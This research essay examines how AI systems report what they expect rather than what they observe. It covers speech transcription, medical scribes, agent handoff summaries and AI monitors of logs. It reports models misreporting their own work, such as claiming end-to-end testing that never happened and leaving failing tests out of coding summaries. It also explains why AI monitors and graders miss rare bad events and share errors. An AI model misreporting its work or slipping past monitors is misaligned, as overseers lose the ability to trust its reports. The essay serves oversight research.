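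A prior should also include the chance that nobody is speaking. Training clips cut to the speech contain little silence, so a model trained on them may treat every recording as if it contained words. Two results suggest that this can change. Aparin and colleagues found that the encoder's vectors could help identify recordings likely to lead to invented text, and adjusting those vectors cut the rate of invention from 86.9% to 27.3%. A Malay version of Whisper whose training included audio without speech wrote words for only 16.7% of the room-noise clips.

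But the Malay version also missed real speech. Zolkepli tested it on recordings of a synthetic voice saying the stock phrases, such as "thank you for watching". It transcribed 41.1% of them correctly, compared with 68.0% for the OpenAI model it was built on. It seems to have learned to expect silence rather than detect it. Zolkepli also trained 33 pairs of models that differed only in whether their training data included the phrases spoken aloud. The models trained on the spoken phrases invented fewer words in 31 pairs and recovered more real phrases in 32.

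### Examinations that never took place

*AI scribes* listen to a medical consultation and draft the note, which the doctor then checks and signs. The note usually includes a section on the physical examination. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) found that two of three commercial scribes sometimes filled in this section after telephone consultations. In one call, the doctor said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't. The note still contained an examination section describing the patient's rash.

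The researchers ran 142 consultations, most of them acted or scripted, through the products, which produced 565 notes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 searched the notes for errors. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then separately reviewed the more important findings and rejected any they could reasonably dispute, and a third model settled disagreements. At least one reported error survived this review in 31.3% of notes. A doctor on the research team checked 21 of the surviving findings and agreed that 20 were errors. An independent clinician checked 12 and agreed with all of them.

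Fox and colleagues found invented examinations in 10 consultations, with about 13 separate errors in total. They give no rate because they didn't know how many of the 142 consultations were remote. Telephone calls are still the clearest test, because a doctor can't listen to a patient's chest over the phone. In a face-to-face visit, the doctor may do so without mentioning it, so a note that reports clear lungs could be right even though the scribe had no evidence for it.

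An expectation about what a note contains is a plausible cause, but the examination details often came from the patient's own account, which the scribe recorded as the doctor's observations. If a product's template or instructions require an examination section, that requirement may have contributed as much as anything the model learned. In a related error with the same ambiguous cause, notes recorded tests that the doctor had only planned, such as a heart trace, as already done.

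Other studies found similar additions. Ontario's purchasing agency gave two simulated recordings to companies that wanted to supply AI scribes to doctors, and medical professionals compared the resulting notes with the recordings. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports that 9 of the 20 approved products invented content. Some notes included "no masses found" although nobody had mentioned masses. The suppliers produced the notes without supervision and could have run the recordings several times, so the results may overstate the products' accuracy. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026) relays a caution that the findings apply to tools in use up to summer 2025.

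Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, tested seven products on eight acted consultations. Inventions accounted for 7.8% of the errors and omissions for 83.8%, but doctors rated 18.8% of the inventions as at least very relevant to care, compared with 5.3% of the omissions. One type of invention was a note that the patient had "no chest pain" when chest pain had never come up. After a consultation about the prostate, four products added a diagnosis the clinician had not made, usually benign prostatic hyperplasia, a common condition.

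These additions are what a typical note would contain, but many other errors are not. One of Draper's scribes recorded a non-smoker as a pipe smoker. In the study by Fox and colleagues, a patient who gave his name as John Smith was recorded as a woman, and another whose name was inaudible was recorded as "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug. Mishearing, or confusion over who said what, explains some of these errors better than a prior does, so an overall rate of invented content does not measure how often systems report what they expect.

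*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) has the best figures for live visits. In 2024, 31 doctors at the University of California, Davis used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them, typically about four hours after the visit. They reported invented content in 11.5% of the rated notes, and in 2.5% they judged it a serious risk to the patient if nobody corrected it. The study doesn't separate invented examinations from other inventions. The doctors volunteered for the trial, and most rated fewer notes than the researchers asked for, so the sample may not be typical.

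### Documents that arrive incomplete or not at all

Laboratory tests with inputs removed show that models sometimes describe files they never received, but much less is known about how often this happens when people upload files. *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, an essay by Anthropic's Claude published by Hetzscholdt (2026), lists several ways an upload can fail without an error message. A scanned PDF may contain no readable text, a length limit may cut off the end of a file, or a link may lead to a login page. The model then receives little except the user's request and perhaps a filename.

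The essay is useful for understanding these mechanisms but is weak evidence of how often they occur, because it gives only the phrase "a meaningful share of cases" and no count. It cites more than 2,000 court cases involving material invented by AI, but these cover many kinds of error and don't show how much harm failed uploads cause. Users' own accounts would also be weak evidence, because someone who gets a wrong summary usually can't tell whether the file failed to arrive or the model read it badly. The company that runs the assistant could find out by comparing its upload records with the model's answers.

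A model may be less likely to notice that parts of a file are missing than that the whole file is, because most of what it expects to see is there. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, some passages in the original notes were redacted, and reviewers found 15 cases in which GPT's summary filled in the redacted information, once with "headache". The summaries also invented follow-up appointments in 11 cases and advice on when to return to hospital in 7. Both are standard parts of an emergency department summary, so the model probably added them because it expected them to be there.

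### The errors that reviewers catch

Studies of systems in use can count only the errors that someone notices. An invented detail that fits the patient is probably harder to notice than a strange one such as "Gemzar". Suppose a set of notes contains 200 invented details, half of them strange and half expected, and doctors catch 90 of the strange ones and 40 of the expected ones. They would report 130 errors instead of 200, and expected details would make up 31% of the reported errors instead of half.

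Those numbers are invented, and none of these studies measured the difference. Fox and colleagues think that plausible additions are easy to miss, but they did not test which errors doctors catch. Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* that additions may be easier to catch than omissions, because the wrong words are on the page and the reader only has to recognise them. Both could be right, since a doctor may spot additions more easily than omissions and still miss most of the additions that look normal. A doctor who reviews a note hours later may also have the same memory problem as Brewer and Treyens's visitors, and remember hearing "no chest pain" because they would expect to have heard it.

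Editing rates alone don't show how carefully doctors check notes. In Taylor and colleagues' editing data, doctors left 14.9% of 960 notes unchanged. But doctors found no problems in 68% of the notes they rated, so many of the unedited notes may have needed no correction. In Ontario, the scribe software did not require doctors to confirm that they had reviewed a note.

A measured error rate can depend more on the reviewer's standard than on the system under review. Fox and colleagues had one AI model judge the same 1,295 possible errors twice, changing only its instructions. The model found at least one error in 27.8% of 115 notes when told to reject any error it could reasonably dispute, and in 96.5% when told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected.

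Some standards deliberately do not count expected-looking additions as errors. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) proposes counting a statement as supported if it is a "medically reasonable inference" from the patient's symptoms. A scribe could therefore add a typical symptom the patient never mentioned and pass, because the symptom fits the case. An unmentioned test or procedure would still count as an invention.

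## What this means for AI reports used in oversight

A doctor who signs an AI-written note was at the consultation and may notice if the note describes an examination that never took place. People who oversee AI agents usually don't watch them work. An agent can run thousands of commands in a day, so the overseer reads a report of them instead.

Some of these reports are summaries that one model writes of another's *activity log*, the record of its commands, messages and results. Others are an agent's account of its own work, which it may write for a user or for itself. When an agent's context fills up, it writes itself a *handoff summary*, loses most of the earlier history and continues from the summary. Overseers also use *automated graders*, which are models that score other models' work, and developers often train on those scores. If an agent works with screens or cameras, the overseer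 may read a model's description of an image without opening the image.

In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic lists cases in which the model reported a software release as healthy without checking it properly, and claimed to have tested its work end to end when it had not. A model that reported what is usual would make the same claims, because most releases are healthy and engineers test most of their work, but so would a model that wrote whatever made its work look thorough.

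### Why errors would gather on unusual events

The worry about prior-driven reports in oversight rests on three claims:

1. Overseers read reports mainly to catch unusual events, such as an agent deleting files it should have kept.
2. Prior-driven reports are usually right about ordinary inputs and wrong about unusual ones.
3. Some of the reports that overseers rely on are prior-driven.

If all three are true, the errors gather where the report matters most, and a good record on ordinary days is little reassurance.

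Bad behaviour can be common, even though overseers mostly want to hear about the unusual. If an agent skips its tests on half of its tasks, a model that has read many such logs might come to expect it. Training text might also lead a model to expect trouble, because people tend to write about server logs when something has gone wrong, just as they tend to write about scans that show disease. If that model then reported what it expected rather than what was in the log, its errors would be false alarms.

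Reports driven by prior expectations go wrong on unusual inputs almost by definition, and the results on altered pictures fit this. Models make the same kind of error on unaltered pictures. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025) tested ten vision-language models on 100 medical images of typical anatomy and 100 of rare variants. Average accuracy was 73% on the typical images and 34% on the rare ones. Depending on the model, 41% to 69% of answers about the rare variants described typical anatomy. Three medical students scored 91.2% on the typical images and 83.0% on the rare ones, so most of the rare variants were recognisable.

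Expectations also make unusual events noticeable. *Agon* (2026), a paper on an automated research system, describes an experiment in which a trained program never touched its target object in 1,280 attempts, though every attempt was reported as having completed normally. The research system didn't detect the problem because, according to the paper, it had no model of normal results to compare the data with. A good monitor needs an expectation and has to check the input against it, a step that is missing when a report is prior-driven.

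### One bad log in a thousand

Suppose that 1 log in 1,000 records something bad. A monitor reports "nothing unusual" for 99.9% of normal logs, but also for 80% of bad ones. These are the results for a million logs:

| | Monitor raises an alarm | Monitor reports "nothing unusual" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad logs | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Normal logs | 999 | 998,001 | 999,000 |
| Total | 1,199 | 998,801 | 1,000,000 |

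The monitor is right about 998,201 logs, so it is 99.8% accurate. But the probability that a log is bad after an all-clear is

$$P(\text{bad}\mid\text{all-clear})=\frac{800}{998{,}801}\approx 0.0008$$

An all-clear report lowers the chance that the log is bad only from 1 in 1,000 to about 0.8 in 1,000. Bad logs get an all-clear 80% of the time and normal logs 99.9% of the time, so by Bayes' rule the all-clear multiplies the odds of a bad log by about 0.8.

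An alarm from the same monitor raises the probability of a real problem from 0.1% to 17%, or about one in six. An overseer should therefore take its alarms seriously and give its all-clears almost no weight, even though a single accuracy figure makes both look reliable.

A program that always printed "nothing unusual" would be 99.9% accurate, slightly better than this monitor. Trained systems can end up behaving almost the same way. *Next-generation cyberattack detection with large language models* (2026) reports that RoBERTa, a small language model the researchers used to classify log entries, came to favour the "normal" label so heavily that it could not detect attacks at all. Its perfect accuracy on mostly normal data hid this failure.

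A less accurate monitor can give a more reliable all-clear. If it were right about 80% of normal logs and 80% of bad ones, an all-clear would lower the risk that a log is bad to 0.25 in 1,000. It would also raise 199,800 false alarms per million logs, which may be more than anyone could check.

The 80% miss rate is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. With a miss rate of 10%, an all-clear would lower the risk to 0.1 in 1,000. The overseer couldn't learn which miss rate is right by checking a random sample, because 1,000 random logs would contain only about one bad log.

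### People also miss rare targets

Wolfe et al. (2005) found that people searching for something miss it more often when it is rare. They missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

Rarer targets can be even harder to spot. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. When an item appeared more than 1% of the time, players spotted it in 92% of cases. Thirty of the items appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players spotted those in only 27% of cases. The miss rate for those 30 items was therefore 73%, close to the invented 80%.

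*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies in which trained radiologists and airport screeners also missed more targets when targets were rare.

One early explanation for why people miss rare targets was that those who seldom find a target become readier to answer "absent", which would resemble relying on a prior expectation. But Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) suggest a different main cause in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. Sixty people searched for a letter T among Ls, with a target in either 10% or 50% of displays. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of rarity on misses.

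A language model has no obvious equivalent of boredom, and it may have no information that bad logs are rare. People in these experiments learn that targets are rare by going through hundreds of displays without one, but a model that reads each log in a new conversation can get this information only from its training or instructions. The human results are still a good reason to test AI monitors on rare events, though they give a poor estimate of how many such events the monitors miss.

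The human effect is also hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, including having two people search together. Only mixing in bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, and it also increased false alarms. This remedy resembles the planted anomalies that developers can use to test monitors.

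### A second model with the same expectations

Adding monitors reduces the risk only if they don't all miss the same bad logs. Suppose a second monitor also gives an all-clear to 80% of bad logs, and the overseer trusts a log only if both monitors clear it. If their misses are independent, 64% of bad logs get through, and the remaining risk is about 0.64 in 1,000. With ten independent monitors, it would be about 0.11 in 1,000. But if all ten miss the same logs because they share the same expectations, the risk stays at 0.8 in 1,000.

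Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random picks. Some of that agreement is expected because some wrong options are more plausible than others. But more accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

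In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) studied 130 models and found that the more accurate models from different developers were, the more similar they were to each other. Two accurate models often agree because both are right, so the researchers measured similarity after subtracting the agreement that accuracy alone would produce.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so voting often failed to select a correct answer that a model had given.

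Statisticians can express this overlap as a number of independent judges. If *n* judges have errors with an average correlation of *ρ*, their votes carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

judges with independent errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it follows from it or contradicts it. The average error correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced less than one such item. When the judges agreed unanimously, they were right 90.9% of the time. An "error" here means disagreeing with the majority of 100 people, and people disagreed about many of the items too, so some of these errors are debatable.

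The pattern seems to be stronger in recent models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time on one dataset, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

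Strong models shared far fewer errors with small open-weight models (a correlation of 0.07). Combining six strong judges with five weak ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the weak judges also make more mistakes. On that dataset, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than the three strong models alone (93.3%). On a second dataset, where the strong models were less accurate, the mixed panel did better (71.3% against 68.0%).

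Shared errors also affect automated graders, which will mark a wrong answer as right if they make the same mistake themselves. Kim and colleagues found that this made weaker models look more accurate than they were, especially models from the grader's own company. Goel and colleagues found that graders gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model had done better on multiple-choice versions of the questions.

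These studies tested knowledge, inference and preferences, not descriptions of what an input contains. Vo and colleagues came closer to testing such descriptions when they used images of altered animals. Nearly all the models' answers gave the usual number of legs, so a vote among those answers would have given the usual number too.

A second model can still help if it gets a different task. Shin (2026, *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*) gave models written descriptions of scans that mentioned both a small lump in the lung and a life-threatening problem, such as a collapsed lung. Models asked to report all important findings nearly always mentioned the life-threatening problem. When asked for a detailed assessment of the lump, GPT-4o mentioned the life-threatening problem only 8% of the time. In a smaller test of newer models, GPT-5 left it out of every valid response,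 while Claude Opus 4.8 still reported it in at least 83% of cases.

Shin then gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the narrow reports from a small model, GPT-4o-mini, along with the original descriptions, and asked it to look for critical omissions. The small model had mentioned none of the dangerous findings in 24 cases, and Sonnet recovered all of them. It also raised false alerts in 12% of 24 matched cases without a dangerous finding. However, a narrow question had caused the omissions, and Sonnet was given a broader one. If both models had expected the scan to be normal, a broader question might not have helped as much.

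The reviewer also had the original input. With only the agent's written account, it would have had little chance of finding an omission, but a reviewer given both may not compare them. Megagon Labs' *When Vision-language models get conflicting Information, Which Signal Does It Trust?* describes tests in which six models received pictures with text that contradicted them. The models mostly followed the text on simple tasks and relied more on the picture on complex ones. A reviewer might therefore accept a plain statement that a form is complete, even when it also has a screenshot showing an empty field.

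### Why tests for lying can miss the error

Tests for lying usually look for a gap between what a model believes and what it states. MASK, a benchmark that Anthropic ran on Mythos 5, establishes what a model believes, then checks whether the model contradicts that belief under pressure from a user or its instructions. An AI monitor might overlook a failed login because the logs it reads rarely contain one. It would then report no failed logins with or without pressure, and it would pass the test because its statement matches its belief.

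Asking the model to admit what it left out has a similar limit. In another of Anthropic's tests, Claude models worked on problems whose answers had leaked into files they could read. The models didn't always mention the leak in their reports, but in the vast majority of cases they admitted seeing it when a follow-up message asked. A model that never registered the failed login can't admit having seen it, though the follow-up may still help if it makes the model read the log again.

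Researchers can also look for signs of dishonesty in a model's internal activity. In one case Anthropic reports, Mythos 5 described in detail an image that had been replaced with a placeholder. Although nothing in the answer indicated fabrication, a tool that translates internal activity into text repeatedly described the model as fabricating, which might have alerted an overseer. But models can also reason convincingly about absent images with no sign of having noticed the absence, and a detector of deliberate fabrication may then find nothing.

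### Dishonest summaries of code

One test in the same system card resembles how people use coding agents. Anthropic gave each model the record of a coding session as if the model had done the work itself. The record contained clear signs of failure, such as failing tests, missing features or design decisions nobody had approved. A final message asked the model for a status report or a description of the change. Some versions of this message were neutral, and others praised the work first.

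Anthropic counted a summary as dishonest if it didn't mention the failures. Claude models before Opus 4.8 wrote dishonest summaries more than half the time. Mythos 5 wrote them much less often, though slightly more often than Opus 4.8. These rates overstate how often this happens in ordinary use, because Anthropic chose sessions where the original model's summary had misled the user. But the records were also shorter than similar ones from real use, and failures are probably easier to overlook in a long session.

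The test does not distinguish between a model's possible reasons for leaving out failures, and all of them count as dishonest. Programmers usually describe a change once it works, so a model that wrote a typical description would leave out the failures without having noticed them. A model might also notice the failures and hide them, go along with the user's praise, or decide that one failing test is too minor to mention. Anthropic acknowledges that there is "no bright line" between ignoring mistakes and missing them, but argues that ignoring them becomes the more likely explanation as models get better at spotting errors.

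Further questions could separate some of the motives. Comparing the neutral requests with the ones that praise the work would show how much the praise matters. Asking directly whether the tests passed would show whether the model can find the failures. A wrong answer would suggest it had missed them, but a right answer would be harder to interpret, because the question might have made it look for the first time.

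Another of Anthropic's tests suggests that recent models often do notice problems. The company planted flaws in datasets or in the code for analysing them, and Mythos 5 identified the problem every time. In one case, 2 of 42 user records had no age, and the code counted those users as 0 years old. Mythos 5 told the user that this lowered the average, but called it a "convention" and kept the zeros. Opus 4.8 treated the same flaw as an error and fixed it. The milder wording could mislead an overseer, but Mythos 5 had clearly identified the problem.

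### Why logs may be safer than pictures

A model that reports on a log can usually reread it, and being able to reread seems to have protected most models from the word-list illusion. Because the log is exact text, the model also avoids the loss of detail that makes extra legs hard to count in images.

Anthropic has tested for something close to prior-driven reporting on text. It notes that Claude often guesses what code does from clues such as a variable's name. In the test, the model answers questions that look easy but require tracing a program through several files. Mythos 5 got all but one right. But the tests were short, and Anthropic warns that they are less predictive of performance on long tasks, where it expects these failures to be most common.

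Rereading helps less when something important is missing. *AbsenceBench* (2025) reports that leading models were unreliable at detecting what had been removed from a text, although a simple program could have done it. Overseers often need to know about omissions, such as a safety check that an agent skipped. A model that expects the check could report that it happened.

A model may also know too little about a particular log to have strong expectations. *Log Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models via Knowledge-Enriched Fusion* (Peng, Chathoth and Lee, 2025) notes that system logs record behaviour specific to one environment, which training text rarely covers. A model should therefore be less likely to fill in details from its expectations. It should also have more trouble recognising unusual entries, which is why the paper's system gives the model past examples of normal and abnormal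 entries.

Newer models also report missing inputs more often, which matters if a log fails to load, but progress has not been steady. For the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic reran its two sets of 500 prompts. When a prompt referred to something that wasn't there, Mythos 5 avoided inventing it 82% of the time, down from 94% for Mythos Preview. When Mythos 5 lacked a tool, the figure was 87%, compared with 95% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic links the weaker results to a greater tendency to attempt an answer, which also helped Mythos 5 answer more factual questions correctly.

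### What agents add to their own notes

The best direct measurements come from handoff summaries. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) gave two small open-weight models office and coding tasks and kept a separate record of which actions they were allowed to take. When each model had to summarise its work and continue from that summary, Chu compared it with the record.

On new tasks, 1.2% of Qwen3-8B's summaries and 2.4% of gpt-oss-20b's contained a made-up restriction. False approvals appeared in 0.1% of Qwen3-8B's summaries and 1.3% of gpt-oss-20b's. The true rates may be higher, because two AI readers checked only the summaries that a simpler program had flagged. The agent sometimes acted on the false approvals that the readers confirmed. Replacing the false sentences with neutral text cut unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, and from 17 to 11 in a later set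 of 48 runs.

Some of the invented restrictions seem to come from what the model expected. In one set of tasks, most of them were claims that publishing to an internal wiki needed approval, a rule that many organisations have but that was not part of these tasks. The agents' instructions had encouraged the idea with the sentence "Some actions need approval", and the invented restrictions became rarer when Chu replaced it. In the new tasks, most of the invented restrictions instead seem to have come from a real event that the model misinterpreted. It had asked to publish to the wrong place, was refused, and concluded that publishing to the right place also needed approval.

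The prior explains the false approvals even less well. Of 42 that Chu traced, 18 followed an approval that was later withdrawn, and 21 followed a remark by someone with no authority to approve anything. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) describes another kind of error, in which an agent's summary recorded a $531 payment to one person that didn't match the transactions the agent had seen. The agent then used the wrong amount in its final answer. Nobody would expect that particular figure, so a copying or calculation error is a more likely cause than a prior.

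The least supported of the three claims is therefore that the reports overseers rely on are prior-driven often enough to matter. The evidence is strong for pictures of unusual things. For agents' notes, the measured rates are low and the causes are mixed. For logs, these studies show that classifiers trained on mostly normal entries can learn to ignore attacks, but they don't measure how often a language model reports a usual event instead of the unusual one in the log. To replace the invented 80% with a real figure, an overseer would have to measure it on their own monitor.

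## What reduces prior-driven reports in models

An overseer whose monitor misses unusual events can reword the request, give the model a closer view of the input, change how it picks each word of its answer, or switch to a model with different training. Researchers have tested all four remedies, mostly on pictures. Rewording the request is the easiest to try, but on its own it has usually helped little.

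### Instructions and warnings

Vo and colleagues told five models to set aside prior knowledge and "answer only based on what is visible". Average accuracy on the altered pictures rose from 17.05% to 18.92%. Asking the models to double-check their answers raised it to 19.75%. Alzahrani and colleagues warned models that some pictures were altered and found a slightly larger gain, 4.3 points, on a different test.

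A more specific warning had a larger effect, though not always a useful one. Vo and colleagues showed two models a labelled picture of an ordinary four-legged animal and another of a five-legged one. In one version they also described the labels as verified and added a hint to the question: "This is an animal with an unusual number of legs." These were the results for the altered animals:

| Model and help given | Correct | Usual number |
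|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, no help | 0.18% | 97.25% |
| o4-mini, examples | 1.84% | 80.51% |
| o4-mini, examples and hint | 8.30% | 13.04% |
| GPT-4.1, no help | 9.52% | 79.67% |
| GPT-4.1, examples | 25.27% | 70.70% |
| GPT-4.1, examples and hint | 60.81% | 30.40% |

With the hint, o4-mini rarely gave the usual number, but 79% of its answers were some other wrong number. The hint ruled out "four" without helping the model count. GPT-4.1 improved much more, but perhaps not by counting. One of its examples had five legs, and so did 68 of the 91 altered animals, so answering "five" every time would have scored about 75%. The results cover only altered animals, so they don't show how often the same hint would make a model miscount an ordinary animal. An overseer couldn't give such a hint, because they need the report to find out which inputs are unusual.

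Making the subject less familiar may work better than telling a model to ignore what it knows. Alam (2026), in *Beyond Perception Errors*, tested 14 models on four kinds of altered picture from Vo and colleagues' set. Turning the pictures upside down raised accuracy from 11.6% to 13.3%. Asking the models to report what they counted as "ITEMs", in a question that didn't mention an animal or a logo, alone raised it to 15.0%. Doing both raised it to 20.7%, a larger gain than the two separate gains combined, and every model improved. The new question about animals also asked for the "visible" legs, so some of the gain may come from clearer wording.

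Alam got the idea from an experiment that asked models to name the winner or loser of finished board games. Half of the questions reversed the usual rule, so a player with three in a row at noughts and crosses lost. The models averaged 67.1% under the usual rules and 52.5% under the reversed ones, where guessing would score 50%. When Alam replaced "winner" and "loser" with meaningless tags, the averages were 65.4% and 63.1%. When the question explained that one tag meant a favourable outcome, accuracy under the reversed rules fell back to 53.5%. The boards were the same throughout, so most of the gap came from the familiar words rather than poor vision.

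Plain questions about the board, such as which player had more pieces, also nearly closed the gap (71.0% and 68.8%). An overseer could similarly try asking how many log entries contain a particular error code instead of whether anything suspicious happened. The experiment did not test logs, though, and the overseer would need to know which code to ask about.

### Looking again

Cropping or enlarging an image can give a model more detail about the part that matters. Cropping also removes some of the surroundings that suggest the usual answer, much as Vo and colleagues did by removing the background.

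Sun and colleagues gave models crops and enlarged views of the altered part of each picture, so the models did not have to find it. With whichever kind of view helped more, accuracy rose by 4.5 points for GPT-5 and 11.8 for Claude Sonnet 4, while the changes for six open-weight models ranged from a loss of 5.7 points to a gain of 0.5. These figures overstate the method's benefit because they use the better view for each model. In real use, a model would also have to work out where to look.

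The results depended on the task. Averaged over the models, crops raised accuracy on everyday products by 4.4 points, but enlarged views lowered accuracy on counting by 3.1 points. A clearer view of the legs may not help a model much if it counts badly. On the altered brain scans, enlarged views cut wrong answers that matched the model's expectations by 10.5 points, but accuracy rose by only 5.3 points. Most of the rest became unclear or wrong in some other way. An overseer might still prefer an unclear answer to a confident report that everything is normal.

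Sun and colleagues also showed the models an ordinary picture beside the altered one and asked them to compare the two. Seven of the eight models did better than with the altered picture alone. GPT-5 gained 7.8 points, while Gemma-3-12B, the exception, lost 8.0. Giving a monitor a normal log for comparison may also help. But the second picture made it harder for the models to tell whether a part was missing, and missing steps are among the things overseers most want to know about.

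Models that can choose when to look more closely at an image often don't. In Vo and colleagues' tests, o4-mini used its image tools on only a minority of questions. It averaged 52% on those, compared with 25% on all questions. The tools may not account for the whole difference, because the model chose which pictures to examine.

Another approach is to have the model describe the parts before it names the whole, so that the word "dog" isn't already in its answer when it counts the legs. Vo and colleagues told the models to locate each leg, count them one by one and then give the number, but accuracy on the altered animals rose only from 2.12% to 2.80%. A model has probably recognised the dog before it writes its first word, which would explain why changing the order of its answer helps so little.

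Instructions to count worked much better for models that had learned a method for counting. Two Molmo models trained to mark the position of each item did so for 63% of requests such as "Count the legs" but 39% of questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" Their accuracy was 45% on the requests and 29% on the questions. For the five general models, the same change of wording made a difference of only 1.2 points.

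### Contrasting the picture with a distorted copy

A developer can also leave the model and the question alone and change how the model picks each word. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, ran a model twice, once with the original picture and once with a copy covered in random noise. The noisy copy contains less evidence, so the answers it produces depend more on the prior. When the researchers added noise to a picture of a black banana, for example, "yellow" and "green" became more likely. Their method, *visual contrastive decoding*, gives each possible next word *y* a score:

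$$\text{score}(y)=(1+a)\log P(y\mid\text{image})-a\log P(y\mid\text{distorted image})$$

The number *a* sets the strength of the correction, and Leng and colleagues normally set it to 1. Suppose a model sees a blue banana and has only two candidate answers:

| Answer | Probability given the image | Probability given the distorted image | Score with *a* = 1 | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
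| Yellow | 0.6 | 0.9 | log(0.6²/0.9) = log 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Blue | 0.4 | 0.1 | log(0.4²/0.1) = log 1.6 | 0.8 |

The new probabilities come from dividing 0.4 and 1.6 by their sum, 2. The model would have answered "yellow", and now it answers "blue".

Bayes' rule helps explain the change. If the distorted image leaves only the prior, the prior odds of yellow over blue are 9 to 1. The real picture lowers them to 1.5 to 1, so its evidence divides the odds by 6. The method divides them by 6 again, which gives 0.25 to 1. With *a* = 1, then, the method counts the picture's evidence twice and leaves the prior in place.

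The formula can also favour very unlikely words. A word with a probability of 0.01 given the original picture and 0.00001 given the distorted copy would score 0.01²/0.00001, or 10, which is higher than the score for "blue". Leng and colleagues therefore exclude any word that is less than a tenth as likely as the most likely word given the original picture.

*Scaling Test-Time Robustness of Vision-Language Models via Self-Critical Inference Framework* (2026) traces this kind of subtraction to earlier systems that answered questions about pictures. *Delve into Visual Contrastive Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) lists other contrasts researchers have tried since, which use no picture, a deceptive instruction or a different field of view.

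### Did contrastive decoding work?

Leng and colleagues reported large improvements on POPE, a 2023 test by Li et al. made up of questions about whether particular objects are in ordinary photographs. Yin, Si and Wang (2025) argue in *The Mirage of Performance Gains* that these improvements had little to do with better use of the picture.

Half of the correct answers in POPE are "yes". On one set of photographs, the small model LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" only 39.2% of the time. Contrastive decoding raised this to 46.4%, and accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%. On another set, the model already answered "yes" too often, 54.0% of the time. The method raised this to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%. The distorted pictures had made the model answer "no" more often, so subtracting those answers favoured "yes".

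Yin and colleagues then tried a rule that changed the answer to "yes" whenever the two options were nearly tied. It scored 89.6% on the first set of photographs, better than contrastive decoding, although it could not have improved the model's visual perception.

The original comparison also had a weak baseline. Leng and colleagues compared their method with a model that picked words at random according to their probabilities, so it sometimes gave an answer it had rated as unlikely. Their method includes a rule that excludes unlikely words, and this rule prevents many of these slips by itself. Yin and colleagues tested three models with three kinds of question on one set of photographs. On average, the full method scored 2.0 points higher than random picking, and the exclusion rule alone scored 1.4 points higher. The rule doesn't account for the remaining 0.6 points, so Yin and colleagues'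 conclusion that contrastive decoding does nothing to reduce prior-driven reports may be slightly too strong.

The method's results in other tests were not much better. It raised the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's picture descriptions that mentioned an absent object from 21.6% to 25.4%. *Retrieval Visual Contrastive Decoding to Mitigate Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that it helped LLaVA-1.5 with colour and position but hurt it on counting and on whether an object was present. For MiniGPT-4, another small model, all four effects were reversed. The samples were small, so chance could explain much of this.

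In *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a newer version of this method. It replaces the picture's vectors with zeros for the second run and penalises words that the picture did not make more likely. On 96 open-ended questions, an AI judge found invented content in 44% of the new version's answers, compared with 75% for ordinary random sampling and 83% for Leng and colleagues' method. Zhao and colleagues warn that the judge may simply have rated cautious answers more highly. Results on four other benchmarks were mixed, and the method takes about twice as much computation as comparable ones.

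These methods may not work well on a picture of a five-legged dog. If a question asks how many legs "this animal" has, a model without the picture can't identify the animal. With the picture, the model can recognise a dog, which makes "four" more likely, so a contrast with no picture could strengthen the wrong answer. The ideal contrast would hide the fifth leg and leave the dog recognisable, but random noise isn't designed to do that.

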